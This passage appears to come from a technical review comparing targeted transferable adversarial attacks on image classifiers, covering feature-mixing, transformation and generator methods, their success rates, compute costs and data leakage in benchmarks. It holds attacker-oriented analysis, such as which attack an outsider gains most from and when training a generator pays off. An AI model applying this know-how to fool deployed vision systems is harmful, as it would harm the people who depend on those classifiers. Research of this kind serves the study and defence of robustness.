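$$u'_i = (1-\alpha_i)\odot u_i + \alpha_i \odot u^{\text{clean}}_{s(i)}.$$

Here $u_i$ holds the current features of photograph $i$, and $s(i)$ is a photograph drawn by shuffling the batch. The mixing ratio $\alpha_i$ is random and differs between channels, the separate feature maps in a layer. Sometimes the shuffle returns the photograph's own clean features, which pull the surrogate back towards the true label. More often it returns another photograph's clean features, which pull the surrogate towards a different label. The perturbation has to produce the target label despite both. Apart from the mixing itself, CFM adds only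 one extra pass through the network.

In the Everywhere Attack experiments, CFM was by far the strongest of the six existing attacks. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, it averaged 60.9% over four victims, compared with 38.6% for the logit attack and 42.2% for SU. With DenseNet-121, the averages were 51.6% for CFM, 24.2% for the logit attack and 28.8% for SU.

CFM trains nothing, and in a benchmark the other images it uses are the rest of the test set. But an attacker with only one photograph would have to find others, so under a strict reading CFM uses auxiliary data. Zeng and colleagues take this view in both of their papers, though they still compare CFM with data-free attacks. CFM needs a tiny fraction of the data that a TTP generator needs, and the images need not show the target class or come from the victim's training set.

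Comparing two older methods gives a rough estimate of how much other images help. The scale-invariant attack averages gradients over darker copies of the photograph, and Admix extends it by blending in other photographs. In Wei and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Admix beat the scale-invariant attack by 3.4 points on DenseNet-121, 6.7 on VGG-16 and 6.3 on Inception-v3. Admix also averages over several blends, so the other images may not account for all of this gain. CFM's lead over the logit attack is much larger. If other images help CFM by a similar amount, most of its lead comes from interference inside the network, which an attacker could partly reproduce with the photograph's own features. Running CFM on a batch of one would test this.

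### Which gains add up

All of these methods can in principle be combined, because they change different parts of the attack, and several of the papers tested combinations. The table gives the targeted success rate, in per cent, of attacks made on ResNet-50 and transferred to VGG-16. Each row compares two attacks from the same experiment, but the number of steps and other settings differ between experiments.

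| Starting attack | Change | Before | After | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $\tau=5$ | add margin calibration | 66.1 | 65.5 | Weng and colleagues |
| Cross-entropy, $\tau=5$ | add angle loss | 66.1 | 72.2 | Weng and colleagues |
| ODI, logit loss | replace loss with margin calibration | 76.8 | 83.7 | Weng and colleagues |
| ODI, logit loss | add SU | 81.0 | 91.7 | Wei and colleagues |
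| Margin calibration | add AaF | 61.0 | 74.7 | Zeng and colleagues (2024) |
| SU | add AaF | 64.7 | 70.1 | Zeng and colleagues (2024) |
| SU | add Everywhere Attack | 63.9 | 67.4 | Zeng and colleagues (2025) |
| CFM | add Everywhere Attack | 77.2 | 81.9 | Zeng and colleagues (2025) |

The gains from temperature and margin calibration don't accumulate because, as Weng and colleagues explain, their gradients point in nearly the same direction. Adding the angle loss does help with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates, but combining it with $\tau=5$ on a VGG-16 surrogate cut success on ResNet-50 from 6.9% to 2.3%. Combining better losses with stronger transformations helps more reliably. With ODI, replacing the logit loss with margin calibration raised average success over nine victims from 53.4% to 57.2% for a ResNet-50 surrogate and from 37.7% to 41.7% for VGG-16, but success fell slightly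 for Inception-v3, from 16.9% to 16.3%.

Some gains clearly overlap. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the logit loss, margin calibration, SU and a method that suppresses other high-scoring labels had success rates between 70.0% and 74.3% before AaF fine-tuning, and between 77.7% and 79.5% after it. Choosing among the better losses matters less after fine-tuning, though ordinary cross-entropy remains well behind at 66.3%. Adding up the improvements that each paper reports over the logit attack would therefore greatly overstate the combined gain. The main experiments on AaF and Everywhere Attack also leave out ODI, the strongest transformation here, so their gains when combined with it could be considerably smaller.

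## Which attacks succeed more often, and at what cost

TTP and M3D need a separate generator for each target label, so most comparisons with iterative attacks use ten fixed labels instead of the hundreds assigned in the ImageNet-Compatible set.

### The ten-target protocol

The usual ten labels come from the TTP experiments: great grey owl, goose, bulldog, hippopotamus, cannon, fire truck, Model T, parachute, snowmobile and street sign. The attacker perturbs every test photograph towards each label in turn, and the targeted success rate is the average over all ten. The ImageNet-Compatible photographs yield 10,000 perturbed images for each victim.

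The protocol uses only ten of the 1,000 labels, which probably overstates generators' success a little, since TTP did somewhat worse on 100 labels than on ten. Iterative attacks show no consistent drop. Liu and colleagues tested three of them on the ten labels and on the assigned targets, with ten victim models common to both tests. H-Aug, which combines several random transformations, averaged 68.3% in both tests. ODI averaged 57.8% on the ten labels and 58.6% on the assigned targets, while S4ST averaged 85.5% and 82.7%.

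Ten labels are also a small sample, however many photographs the test uses. If an attack succeeds on 90% of photographs for nine labels and never for the tenth, its average is 81%, and a table of averages would not show the failure. The protocol also doesn't measure the resources an attacker would need to target an eleventh label.

The main comparisons all use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. This probably doesn't favour iterative attacks over generators, because generators also depend on a good surrogate. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, TTP reached success rates of only 27% to 46%, whereas S4ST with VGG-16 averaged 76.8% on seven convolutional networks and 54.4% on seven transformers. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from different tests with different victim models.

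### AaF against two generators

Zeng and colleagues compared iterative attacks fine-tuned with AaF against TTP and C-GSP. For TTP they downloaded the ten generators that its authors had released, and for C-GSP they trained one generator for all ten labels on ImageNet's training set. The iterative attacks ran for about 170 steps and used only random resizing, which is a weak transformation by current standards. Targeted success rates at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, in per cent, were:

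| Budget | Victim | Logit loss + AaF | Margin calibration + AaF | Suppressing rival labels + AaF | SU + AaF | TTP | C-GSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Inception-v3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| 8/255 | DenseNet-121 | 44.8 | 44.1 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 38.6 | 8.3 |
| 8/255 | VGG-16 | 44.4 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 44.2 | 10.2 |
| 8/255 | Average | 30.6 | 30.6 | 33.0 | 31.5 | 29.5 | 6.3 |
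| 16/255 | Inception-v3 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 24.4 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 30.1 |
| 16/255 | DenseNet-121 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 67.5 |
| 16/255 | VGG-16 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 75.4 | 57.0 |
| 16/255 | Average | 59.1 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 59.4 | 64.9 | 51.5 |

TTP's lead at 16/255 comes entirely from Inception-v3, where it is 15 points ahead of the best iterative attack. On the other two victim models, it is level or slightly behind. At 8/255, the iterative attacks lose about half their success rate, and C-GSP loses almost all of its success rate. Zeng and colleagues think C-GSP loses more because generators produce patterns that resemble the target, and a smaller perturbation budget leaves less room for those patterns.

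That may be right, but the test at 8/255 is probably unfair to the generators, because an attacker limited to 8/255 would train generators for that budget. Zeng and colleagues describe only one set of generators, so they apparently used the same ones at both budgets. The main TTP experiments used 16/255, and halving or clipping the output of a generator trained to use that range will not necessarily produce a good pattern.

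By 2024, a fairly simple iterative attack could roughly match TTP, a generator from 2021, on two of three victim models. But TTP is no longer the strongest generator, and random resizing is far from the strongest transformation.

### Fifteen victims

Liu and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison, testing their attack, S4ST, and 12 others on 15 victim models under the ten-target protocol with a budget of 16/255. S4ST randomly rescales the image and separate blocks of it before computing each gradient, and adds random flips and colour changes. The table gives the average targeted success rate, in per cent, for each group of victim models. The third group contains one network trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each photograph, and two trained on stylised images.

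| Attack | Extra images | 5 convolutional networks | 5 transformers | 3 trained on altered images | 2 adversarially trained | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4ST | none | 93.3 | 77.7 | 87.8 | 23.2 | 77.7 |
| SASD-WS | 1.2 million | 90.1 | 61.2 | 94.5 | 16.6 | 71.6 |
| CFM | rest of the batch | 87.6 | 63.2 | 91.8 | 21.8 | 71.5 |
| DRA | 1.2 million | 63.2 | 58.1 | 90.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| M3D | 50,000 | 80.7 | 58.7 | 81.8 | 7.2 | 63.8 |
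| H-Aug | none | 81.0 | 55.7 | 70.0 | 7.1 | 60.5 |
| Slightly robust surrogate | 1.2 million | 64.4 | 44.1 | 73.3 | 28.1 | 54.6 |
| ODI | none | 71.3 | 44.3 | 73.4 | 7.9 | 54.2 |
| TTP | 50,000 | 53.6 | 26.0 | 60.2 | 4.2 | 39.1 |
| C-GSP | 1.2 million | 44.0 | 20.1 | 46.7 | 1.6 | 30.9 |
| SU | none | 37.9 | 13.3 | 48.0 | 0.9 | 26.8 |

S4ST has the highest average success rate and needs no extra images. Its lead is largest on transformers, where it is 14 points ahead of CFM and 16 ahead of SASD-WS. On convolutional networks it is only 3 points ahead of SASD-WS.

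The amount of data is a poor guide to success. Attacks without extra images range from 26.8% to 77.7%. Those that train on extra images range from 71.6% down to 11.2%, the score of a universal perturbation trained on 50,000 images. C-GSP used 24 times as many images as M3D and did half as well. (It also had to cover several labels with one generator, which M3D did not.)

DRA has a higher average success rate than M3D across the 15 victim models only because two of them are adversarially trained. On the other 13, M3D averages 72.5% and DRA 67.5%.

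### Where extra data still win

On the two adversarially trained victim models, DRA had success rates of 73.4% and 71.8%, while S4ST had 18.1% and 28.3%. No attack in the comparison except DRA exceeded 32% on either model. DRA's fine-tuning probably makes the surrogate's gradients similar to those of an adversarially trained network. The slightly robust surrogate, used with a much weaker transformation, also beat S4ST on both models.

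More computation raises S4ST's success rate but does not close the gap. In a separate test with the assigned targets, S4ST succeeded 13.7% and 21.2% of the time on the same kinds of victim. Averaging the gradient over ten transformed copies at each step raised these rates to 25.0% and 35.3%. Using four surrogates at once gave 27.2% and 39.3%.

These victims are also only mildly robust. The second was trained to resist changes of apparently no more than 0.5/255. When Liu and colleagues tried a network trained with twice that radius, S4ST's success fell from 21.2% to 2.2%. They did not report DRA's success on that network, so it is unclear whether DRA keeps its advantage against more robust networks. Adversarial training is much better at preventing the attacker's chosen label than at preventing mistakes in general. S4ST's targeted examples still made the two milder networks misclassify more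 than half of the photographs they had classified correctly.

Extra data also helped on the network trained only on stylised images. DRA reached 90.2% there and SASD-WS 88.3%, compared with 68.1% for S4ST.

DRA's advantage on adversarially trained models comes with a 30-point drop on ordinary convolutional networks. On average, S4ST scores 18.5 points higher than DRA if the victim is one of the 13 other models, and 49.4 points lower if it is adversarially trained. If these averages hold, an attacker who doesn't know how the victim was trained does better with DRA once they think the chance of adversarial training is above about 27%.

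### How fair the comparison is

The attack that Liu and colleagues designed came first in their own table. Researchers tend to tune their own method carefully and run others with default settings, so the other attacks' scores are worth checking against other sources.

TTP's success rates are similar across papers. The TTP paper reports 30.2% on a network trained only on stylised images and 87.4% on one trained on both stylised and ordinary images, and Liu and colleagues measured 27.8% and 84.1%. On Inception-v3 they measured 38.4%, close to the 39.8% in the AaF experiments. The results for C-GSP agree less closely. Liu and colleagues measured 20.5% on Inception-v3, while the C-GSP generator that Zeng and colleagues trained reached 30.1%. Adding ten percentage points to all of C-GSP's results would put it ahead of TTP but still far behind M3D.

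S4ST and the other iterative attacks all ran for 900 steps, so the number of steps is less of a problem than it looks. Long runs do suit S4ST particularly well, because an attack with very varied transformations takes longer to converge. Liu and colleagues chose 900 steps for this reason.

The choice of transformation matters much more. They ran all the retrained surrogates with DI, the original random resizing, which on an ordinary ResNet-50 is one of the weaker options. Ten victims appear in both of their main tests, which makes a rough comparison possible:

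| Surrogate | Transformation | Average over ten victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | DI | 22.8% |
| Retrained with SASD-WS | DI | 75.7% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | S4ST | 85.5% |
| Retrained with SASD-WS | S4ST | not tested |

(The first row uses the assigned targets and the others the ten labels, but switching between them changed the scores of other attacks by at most 3 points.)

Retraining the surrogate adds about 53 points to a weak attack, and S4ST's transformations add about 63. Liu and colleagues never combined them. Because the two methods change different parts of the attack, combining them would probably work better than using either alone. S4ST already exceeds 93% on convolutional networks, so most of the gain would have to come from transformers and robust victims. The same applies to combining S4ST with CFM, which Liu and colleagues ran with RDI, a slightly better version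 of DI.

The table is good evidence that an attacker can reach 77.7% without extra images. Extra images could still help, because the best attack for someone who has them may well be S4ST on a retrained surrogate. The generators could also improve, as TTP did when Weng and colleagues changed its loss.

The perturbations also differ in size. All the attacks change each colour value by at most 16/255, but iterative attacks change more of the values by the full amount. The average Euclidean length of the perturbation was 23.56 for S4ST, 19.87 for TTP, 19.20 for M3D and 15.41 for C-GSP. To match M3D's length, S4ST's limit would have to be lowered to about 13/255.

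Nobody has run that test, but the AaF experiments allow a crude estimate. Halving the budget lowered the iterative attacks' success rates by about 28 points, or 3.5 points for each 1/255. At that rate, S4ST would lose about 11 points of its 14-point lead over M3D, though it would probably lose less because it succeeds by a wider margin. Arguably, no correction is needed, because the generators had the same budget and did not use all of it. That is reasonable if the budget is just a limit set for the comparison, but less so if it is meant to represent what people can see.

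### An independent benchmark

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues does not include S4ST, but it does test both kinds of attack, and none of the competing methods is the focus of the paper. The iterative attacks ran for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255. The averages below leave out ResNet-50, the nominal surrogate, and cover seven other ordinary networks and five defences:

| Attack | Trains on extra images | Average over 12 victims |
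|---|---|---|
| L2T | no | 53.0% |
| M3D | yes | 43.3% |
| SASD-WS | yes | 38.2% |
| Everywhere Attack | no | 36.4% |
| MBA | yes | 35.8% |
| CFM | no | 32.4% |
| TTP | yes | 26.5% |
| AIM | yes | 19.4% |
| ODI | no | 15.4% |
| Logit loss | no | 11.2% |

L2T, which learns during the attack which transformations to apply, was designed for untargeted attacks, but it scored nearly 10 points higher than M3D without using any training images. This independently supports the view that a good enough transformation can beat a trained generator.

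Wang and colleagues conclude instead that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally outperform those designed for untargeted ones. They describe Everywhere Attack as the best of the group, but in their table L2T beats it on all seven ordinary networks. The table's row for an attack called OPS looks like a mistake. OPS scores 45.2% on an adversarially trained network and 36.3% on a second defence, where every other transformation scores 0.2% or less. Those scores are close to the error rates that even weak attacks get in the benchmark's untargeted tests, so the row may mix targeted and untargeted success rates.

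The benchmark is less kind to the other iterative attacks. Four victims (Inception-v3, ViT, PiT and Swin) also appear in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, and the average success rates on them are very different:

| Attack | Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 70.8% | 38.2% |
| SASD-WS | 70.7% | 38.5% |
| M3D | 64.1% | 47.0% |
| ODI | 52.3% | 17.0% |
| TTP | 32.1% | 21.0% |
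| SU | 15.4% | 2.7% |

M3D trails CFM by 7 points in one test and leads it by 9 in the other, partly because the tests use different setups. Wang and colleagues set out to measure each idea separately, so by default they add it to the plain momentum attack. Liu and colleagues also add random resizing, gradient blurring and a calibrated loss, and run the attack for three times as many steps. None of these additions helps a trained generator such as M3D. A real attacker would use every easy improvement, so the setup of Liu and colleagues is closer to practice.

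The benchmark's generators and iterative attacks may also have used different surrogates. The generators TTP and M3D both did slightly better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, supposedly the network they were trained against, which would be odd if it were the same ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights from the torchvision library, trained with heavier augmentation. The surrogates would differ if they used those weights for the iterative attacks but took generators that other people had trained against the older weights.

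The target labels may differ too. TTP and M3D need a separate generator for each label, so their rows are unlikely to cover all the assigned targets, which the iterative attacks presumably used. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks across categories, and with this many differences, the ranking of M3D against CFM is weak evidence of which succeeds more often. L2T's lead is stronger evidence because the differences mostly put it at a disadvantage.

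### Equal steps or equal time

Some attacks do far more computation per step than others, so giving each the same number of steps may not be a fair comparison. Suya and colleagues ran each of 11 iterative attacks both for 100 steps and for 30 minutes per batch of images. In the targeted tests on DenseNet-201, after 100 steps, SMI-FGSM, which averages gradients over altered copies of the image, was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing. But MIDI-FGSM overtook it in the 30-minute runs because it could complete almost twice as many steps in that time.

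MIDI-FGSM succeeded less than 20% of the time at 40 steps, which earlier work had used for targeted attacks. Running it longer raised its success rate to nearly 80%, and this took less time than an Admix-based attack needed for its first 40 steps.

However, an attacker can't easily tell when to stop. The examples fooled the local models almost immediately, long before they transferred well. The local loss kept falling after success on the victim levelled off somewhere between 500 and 750 seconds. MIDI-FGSM's success rate then fluctuated between 70% and 80%. Suya and colleagues did not time any generators, so their results only compare iterative attacks with each other.

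When attacks are given equal running time, S4ST's lead over its closest data-free rivals is larger than it appears in the tables. On ResNet-50, 900 steps take 1.45 seconds per image for S4ST, 5.11 for ODI and 5.64 for H-Aug. In the 1.45 seconds S4ST needs, ODI would finish about 255 steps and H-Aug about 230. S4ST is fast because it enlarges an image by cropping a patch and stretching it to the original size, so the surrogate never processes a larger image. The plain momentum attack takes 1.24 seconds, so S4ST's transformations add only about 0.2 seconds in total.

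### When training a generator pays off

Most of the time a generator needs goes into training, before it is used on any photographs. Liu and colleagues trained the M3D generator for the label "street sign" on an RTX 4090 graphics card, the same type of card they used to time S4ST. Training took ten hours and gave a success rate of about 60%. S4ST exceeded 80% on the same label and takes 1.45 seconds per image, or about 24 minutes for 1,000 photographs.

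Let $C$ be the training time for one label, $a$ the time an iterative attack takes per image and $b$ the time a trained generator takes. For $n$ images, the generator is faster when $C + nb < na$, so the break-even point is

$$n^* = \frac{C}{a-b}.$$

M3D takes $C = 36{,}000$ seconds to train and then $b$ seconds per image, while S4ST needs no training but takes $a = 1.45$ seconds per image. If $b$ is around 0.015, the time Yang and colleagues gave for C-GSP, the two methods take equally long at $n^*$, about 25,000 images. S4ST is faster for making fewer photographs than that pass as street signs. For a million photographs, S4ST would need about 17 days and M3D only 14 hours, including training.

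The break-even point is based only on time, not on success rates. If the averages over the 15 victim models held, attacking 25,000 photographs would give about 19,400 successes with S4ST and 16,000 with M3D. Training M3D would save the attacker no time and would give about 3,400 fewer successes.

Training an M3D generator for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels would take 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months on one GPU. S4ST can attack the 1,000 images in the ImageNet-Compatible set, with their assigned targets, in 24 minutes. At that rate, perturbing 1,000 images towards every one of the 1,000 labels would take about 400 hours, 25 times less than M3D's training. The M3D generators would save time only after about 25 million images, or 25,000 per label.

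Conditional generators reduce the training time and storage, but Zeng and colleagues still call both prohibitive for a label set as large as ImageNet's in the Everywhere Attack paper. For the million images above, Yang and colleagues' 20 C-GSP generators would take less time than S4ST if each trained in less than about 20 hours. However, their average success rate on the assigned targets was only 29.1% with an Inception-v3 surrogate.

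Training compute is a much weaker objection to retrained surrogates such as SASD-WS, which need only one round of training for all labels. After that, an attack with DI should take about as long per image as S4ST, because retraining doesn't change the network's size. SASD-WS is therefore the practical data-dependent choice for an attacker who wants to target many labels, and it also has the highest average success rate of any attack that trains on extra images.

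S4ST also had to be tuned once. Liu and colleagues spent two and a quarter hours tuning its four settings on 50 of the test photographs, about as long as it takes to attack 5,600 images. Anyone who uses the published settings can skip this step, just as anyone whose target label is among the ten with released TTP generators can skip training one.

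## Whether overlap with the victim's data inflates the results

In most of the experiments so far, the surrogate and the victims were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Attacks that train on extra images usually take those from ImageNet too. Liu and colleagues, who designed S4ST, call this data leakage and argue that it violates the strict black-box setting. If they are right, some published success rates were measured under conditions that attackers would rarely have outside a laboratory.

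### How the victim's data get into an attack

The victim's data can reach an attack by several routes:

- **Training leakage.** The attacker trains a generator, a universal perturbation or the surrogate on images from the victim's dataset. TTP does this with ImageNet photographs.
- **Model leakage.** The attack takes guidance from a network that has already learned from the victim's dataset. This may be the frozen classifier that scores a generator's output during training, or a network that turns the target class into a list of numbers for the generator.
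- **Tuning leakage.** The attacker tries out settings on the victims and keeps the ones that work best.

In their comparison of 13 attacks, Liu and colleagues mark which ones they think involve training or tuning leakage:

| Attack | Trained on the victims' dataset | Tuned on the victims |
|---|---|---|
| DFA, M3D, C-GSP, DRA, slightly robust surrogate, SASD-WS | yes | yes |
| TTP, IAA | yes | unclear |
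| SU, CFM, ODI, H-Aug | no | yes |
| S4ST | no | no |

(DFA is a universal perturbation, and IAA refines the surrogate using 5,000 images.)

Readers can check the first column against the papers, which describe their training images. The second column concerns how researchers chose their settings, which Liu and colleagues don't document for each attack. Its entry for ODI is clearly right, because ODI's designers compared 3D objects on the same victims they used in their main results. If the other entries are right too, none of the older data-free attacks in the table was strictly black-box.

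Tuning leakage could inflate the results a lot. With the settings common in earlier targeted work, the random resizing method DI averages 22.4% over 14 victims. Liu and colleagues raised this to 36.6% by adjusting the resizing, and raised its variant RDI from 27.3% to 41.7%. An attacker who could watch the victims' responses might therefore gain about 14 points from a minor adjustment. But nobody had found these gains until years after both methods came out, which suggests that earlier researchers hadn't tuned them very thoroughly on the victims or anything else.

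S4ST seems to have lost little by not using the victims' responses. Its scaling step alone averages 58.2% with settings chosen on the surrogate, compared with 61.6% at the best strength in a separate test on victims. The true loss may be smaller than this gap, because Liu and colleagues chose those settings for the complete attack rather than for scaling alone.

S4ST also has a small data leak. Liu and colleagues criticise CFM for needing the test images, but they searched for S4ST's settings using 50 photographs from the test set. Fifty other photographs would probably have worked just as well. A bigger problem is that their table has no column for model leakage, where S4ST would need a mark because it computes every gradient on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

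In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) focus on model leakage in targeted attacks described as cross-domain, meaning that the attacker's images come from a different dataset than the victim's. They argue that in five such attacks (CDA, TTP, CGNC, TTAA and the feature distribution attack), the classifier that guides the attack had already been trained on the victim's supposedly unknown dataset.

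Their own attack, CD-MTA, has a different leak. They chose which layer of the surrogate to use by measuring success on the black-box victims, using the same 800 target classes as the main test. Several layers worked about equally well, so the choice probably didn't inflate the results much. Still, an attacker without access to the victims could not have chosen the layer this way.

### How leakage distorts the threat

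Suppose a clinic trains a classifier on its own private scans, and its security team reads that TTP makes unseen networks give a chosen label to about 80% of images. That rate is for an attacker who has 1,300 of the victim's training images for the target class and a classifier trained on the whole dataset. A former employee might have both, but an outsider probably has neither, so the clinic will overestimate the danger if it takes 80% as the risk from outsiders.

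The clinic could also make the opposite mistake and decide that keeping the scans private is enough protection, if every strong attack seems to need the victim's training data. Gonçalves and colleagues worry about this. Robust classifiers tend to be less accurate on clean images, so an owner who thinks outsiders are harmless has a reason to choose a weaker defence.

A benchmark full of leakage can't correct this second mistake, because it never measures what an outsider can do. And if researchers compare a poorly tuned data-free attack with a generator trained on the victim's images, the outsider looks even weaker. How large either error is depends on what happens when researchers remove the overlap, and most tests remove only part of it:

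| Test | Source images in training | Information about the target | Guiding classifier learned from | Victim learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP on paintings | paintings | 1,300 ImageNet photographs per class | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| TTAA on paintings | paintings | 1,300 ImageNet photographs per class | probably ImageNet | ImageNet |
| CD-MTA, unseen classes | 200 ImageNet classes | one photograph per attack | ImageNet | ImageNet |
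| CD-MTA, other datasets | 200 ImageNet classes | one photograph per attack | ImageNet | another dataset |

All four tests measure targeted success.

### Training on paintings

Naseer and colleagues trained a second version of TTP on paintings instead of ImageNet photographs, then used it to perturb ImageNet's validation images. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar experiment with TTP and their own generator, TTAA. Like TTP, TTAA learns to alter images so that the surrogate's class scores match those for a real target photograph. It also learns to fool a small network that is trained to judge whether the surrogate's internal features came from a real target photograph.

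The table gives the average targeted success rate on unseen victims, in per cent, after training on ImageNet photographs and after training on paintings.

| Surrogate | TTP, tested by Naseer and colleagues | TTP, tested by Wang, Yang and colleagues | TTAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 37.9 → 36.5 | 36.9 → 36.7 | 76.0 → 42.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.4 → 59.6 | 60.4 → 52.7 | 70.7 → 61.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.7 → 77.5 | 67.8 → 58.1 | 82.1 → 68.1 |

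In the experiment by Naseer and colleagues, TTP did only 1.4 points worse on average when trained on paintings instead of photographs. For two of the 12 pairs of networks, the version trained on paintings did better. The source images evidently don't need to be photographs or come from the victim's dataset.

TTAA lost much more, and its average lead over TTP shrank from 21 points to 8. Much of its apparent advantage may therefore have depended on ImageNet images. But this experiment isn't enough to tell, because Wang, Yang and colleagues also switched the test images to paintings. Paintings may be harder to push towards "goose" than photographs. That would also explain why TTP lost about 6 points in their experiment but almost nothing in the one that kept ImageNet photographs for testing.

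The results from Wang, Yang and colleagues call for caution for other reasons too. They used only three target labels, and their adversarially trained DenseNet-121 was probably only slightly robust. They report that TTP, trained on paintings with a ResNet-50 surrogate, succeeds against it 72.1% of the time, while other groups measured success rates of a few per cent on most adversarially trained networks.

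Neither experiment tests an attacker with no data from the victim's domain, although Wang, Yang and colleagues set out to study that case. Both train with ImageNet photographs of each target class, and TTP's guiding classifier was trained on all of ImageNet. The paper describes TTAA's source models as trained on paintings, but also as the commonly used PyTorch models, which normally come with ImageNet weights.

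If the guiding classifiers were trained on ImageNet, it isn't surprising that paintings work, because the paintings only give the generator something to alter. The generator learns about geese from the classifier and the target photographs.

### Targets that the generator never saw

CD-MTA tries to avoid learning about particular classes. Its generator takes an image to perturb and any photograph of the target, and is meant to make the surrogate's internal features for the perturbed image resemble those for the photograph. In principle, this works for a class that does not appear in training.

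An encoder $E$ turns both images into grids of features, $z_s$ for the source image and $z_t$ for the target. At every position in the grid, the generator then computes

$$z_s' = \gamma(z_t)\odot\frac{z_s-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}+\beta(z_t).$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the source features at that position. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the feature equivalent of the source's brightness and contrast. Small convolutional layers compute the new scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ from the target's features. After several such rounds, a decoder produces the perturbation, which the attack blurs and clips to the budget of 16/255.

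AIM, described earlier, also adjusts its features with a guiding photograph. But AIM's training uses the surrogate's class scores, whereas CD-MTA minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\big[1-\cos\big(h(x'),h(x_t)\big)\big] + \big[1-\cos\big(E(x'),E(x_t)\big)\big],$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $x_t$ the target photograph and $h$ an intermediate layer of the surrogate. No label or class score appears in it. The second term asks the generator's own encoder, held fixed for this purpose, to find the target's features in the altered image. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, adding this term roughly doubled success on two transformers, from 4.1% to 8.9% on ViT and from 7.9% to 15.1% on DeiT. It made little difference on convolutional networks.

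CD-MTA did best with features from a layer with a 14×14 grid, and worse with the later 7×7 grid or the class scores. Gonçalves and colleagues think the last layers are too specific to the classes and dataset the surrogate was trained on. If so, an attacker who can't match the victim's data should avoid the layers that TTP and ordinary iterative attacks rely on.

To test this, they trained generators on 200 ImageNet classes and aimed only at the other 800. The averages below are for a ResNet-50 surrogate and eight unseen victims:

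| Generator | How it learns the target | Targeted success on unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | label number | 0.1% |
| CGNC | CLIP text description | 1.1% |
| GAKer | photograph, processed by the surrogate | 13.8% |
| CD-MTA | photograph, processed by its own encoder | 27.9% |

C-GSP's result means little because a label's number carries no information about a class the generator never trained on. CGNC's result is more informative because CLIP gives it a meaningful description of every class. In its own tests on eight labels it had trained on, CGNC usually succeeded about half the time. The generator had apparently learned what to produce for each description in its training set, but not how to use descriptions in general.

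Another check supports this explanation. Gonçalves and colleagues made 40,000 adversarial examples per attack, aimed at the 800 unseen classes, and measured what share of the misclassified ones the victims assigned to one of the 200 training classes. The share was about 30% for CGNC and GAKer, about 20% for random noise, and close to the random-noise level for CD-MTA.

Testing a conditional generator only on labels from its training set can greatly overstate how well it would perform on new labels. This inflation concerns the generator's training labels, not the victim's dataset. The surrogate and the victims had all learned the 800 "unseen" classes. Gonçalves and colleagues criticise GAKer for passing the target photograph through such a surrogate during the attack. CD-MTA avoids that step, but it was trained using the same kind of surrogate.

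If the surrogate has a label for the target, S4ST is a much better choice. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and the same pixel budget, it reached 85.9% on Inception-v3, 63.0% on ViT and 63.2% on DeiT, compared with 7.0%, 8.9% and 15.1% for CD-MTA. The tests used different images and possibly different versions of the victims, but these differences are unlikely to explain gaps this large. CD-MTA's advantage is that it can also target things the surrogate has no label for.

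### Victims trained on other datasets

Gonçalves and colleagues also used the generators trained on ImageNet to attack classifiers for seven other datasets. Three of these datasets require fine distinctions between kinds of birds, aircraft or cars. The other four cover everyday objects (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10) and house numbers (SVHN).

The results need a baseline. Suppose a perturbation ruins the image so badly that the victim always answers "ship". Averaged over ten possible targets, this counts as 10% success, although the attacker has no control over the answer. The table compares the average targeted success rate over three surrogates with this chance level, in per cent:

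| Victim's dataset | Approximate chance level | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 9.7 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 11.3 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10.1 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 17.2 |

CGNC's results are almost exactly at chance, so its apparent win on STL-10 isn't evidence that the attack works. CD-MTA beats chance by a factor of more than ten on the three fine-grained datasets, so it clearly has some control over the victim's predictions there. It has a little control on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and almost none on CIFAR-10. On STL-10 it scores below chance, probably because the victim still recognises many of the original objects.

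These are the best direct results here for targeted attacks on victims trained on a different dataset with different labels. They show that such attacks can work but usually fail. Even on the fine-grained datasets, about nine attempts in ten miss the target.

Some overlap may remain even here. Classifiers for small, specialised datasets often start from ImageNet weights and are then fine-tuned on the new labels. If the bird, aircraft and car classifiers were trained this way, that could help explain why CD-MTA works better on them than on classifiers for the everyday objects in CIFAR.

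The comparison also lacks an iterative attack. An attacker with a ResNet-50 and one photograph of the target could optimise the attacked image directly, using a feature-matching loss like CD-MTA's, without 65,000 training images or three days on a graphics card. Inkawhich and colleagues had already obtained some targeted transfer between models with disjoint labels. CD-MTA's results therefore don't show that targeted transfer between datasets requires a trained generator.

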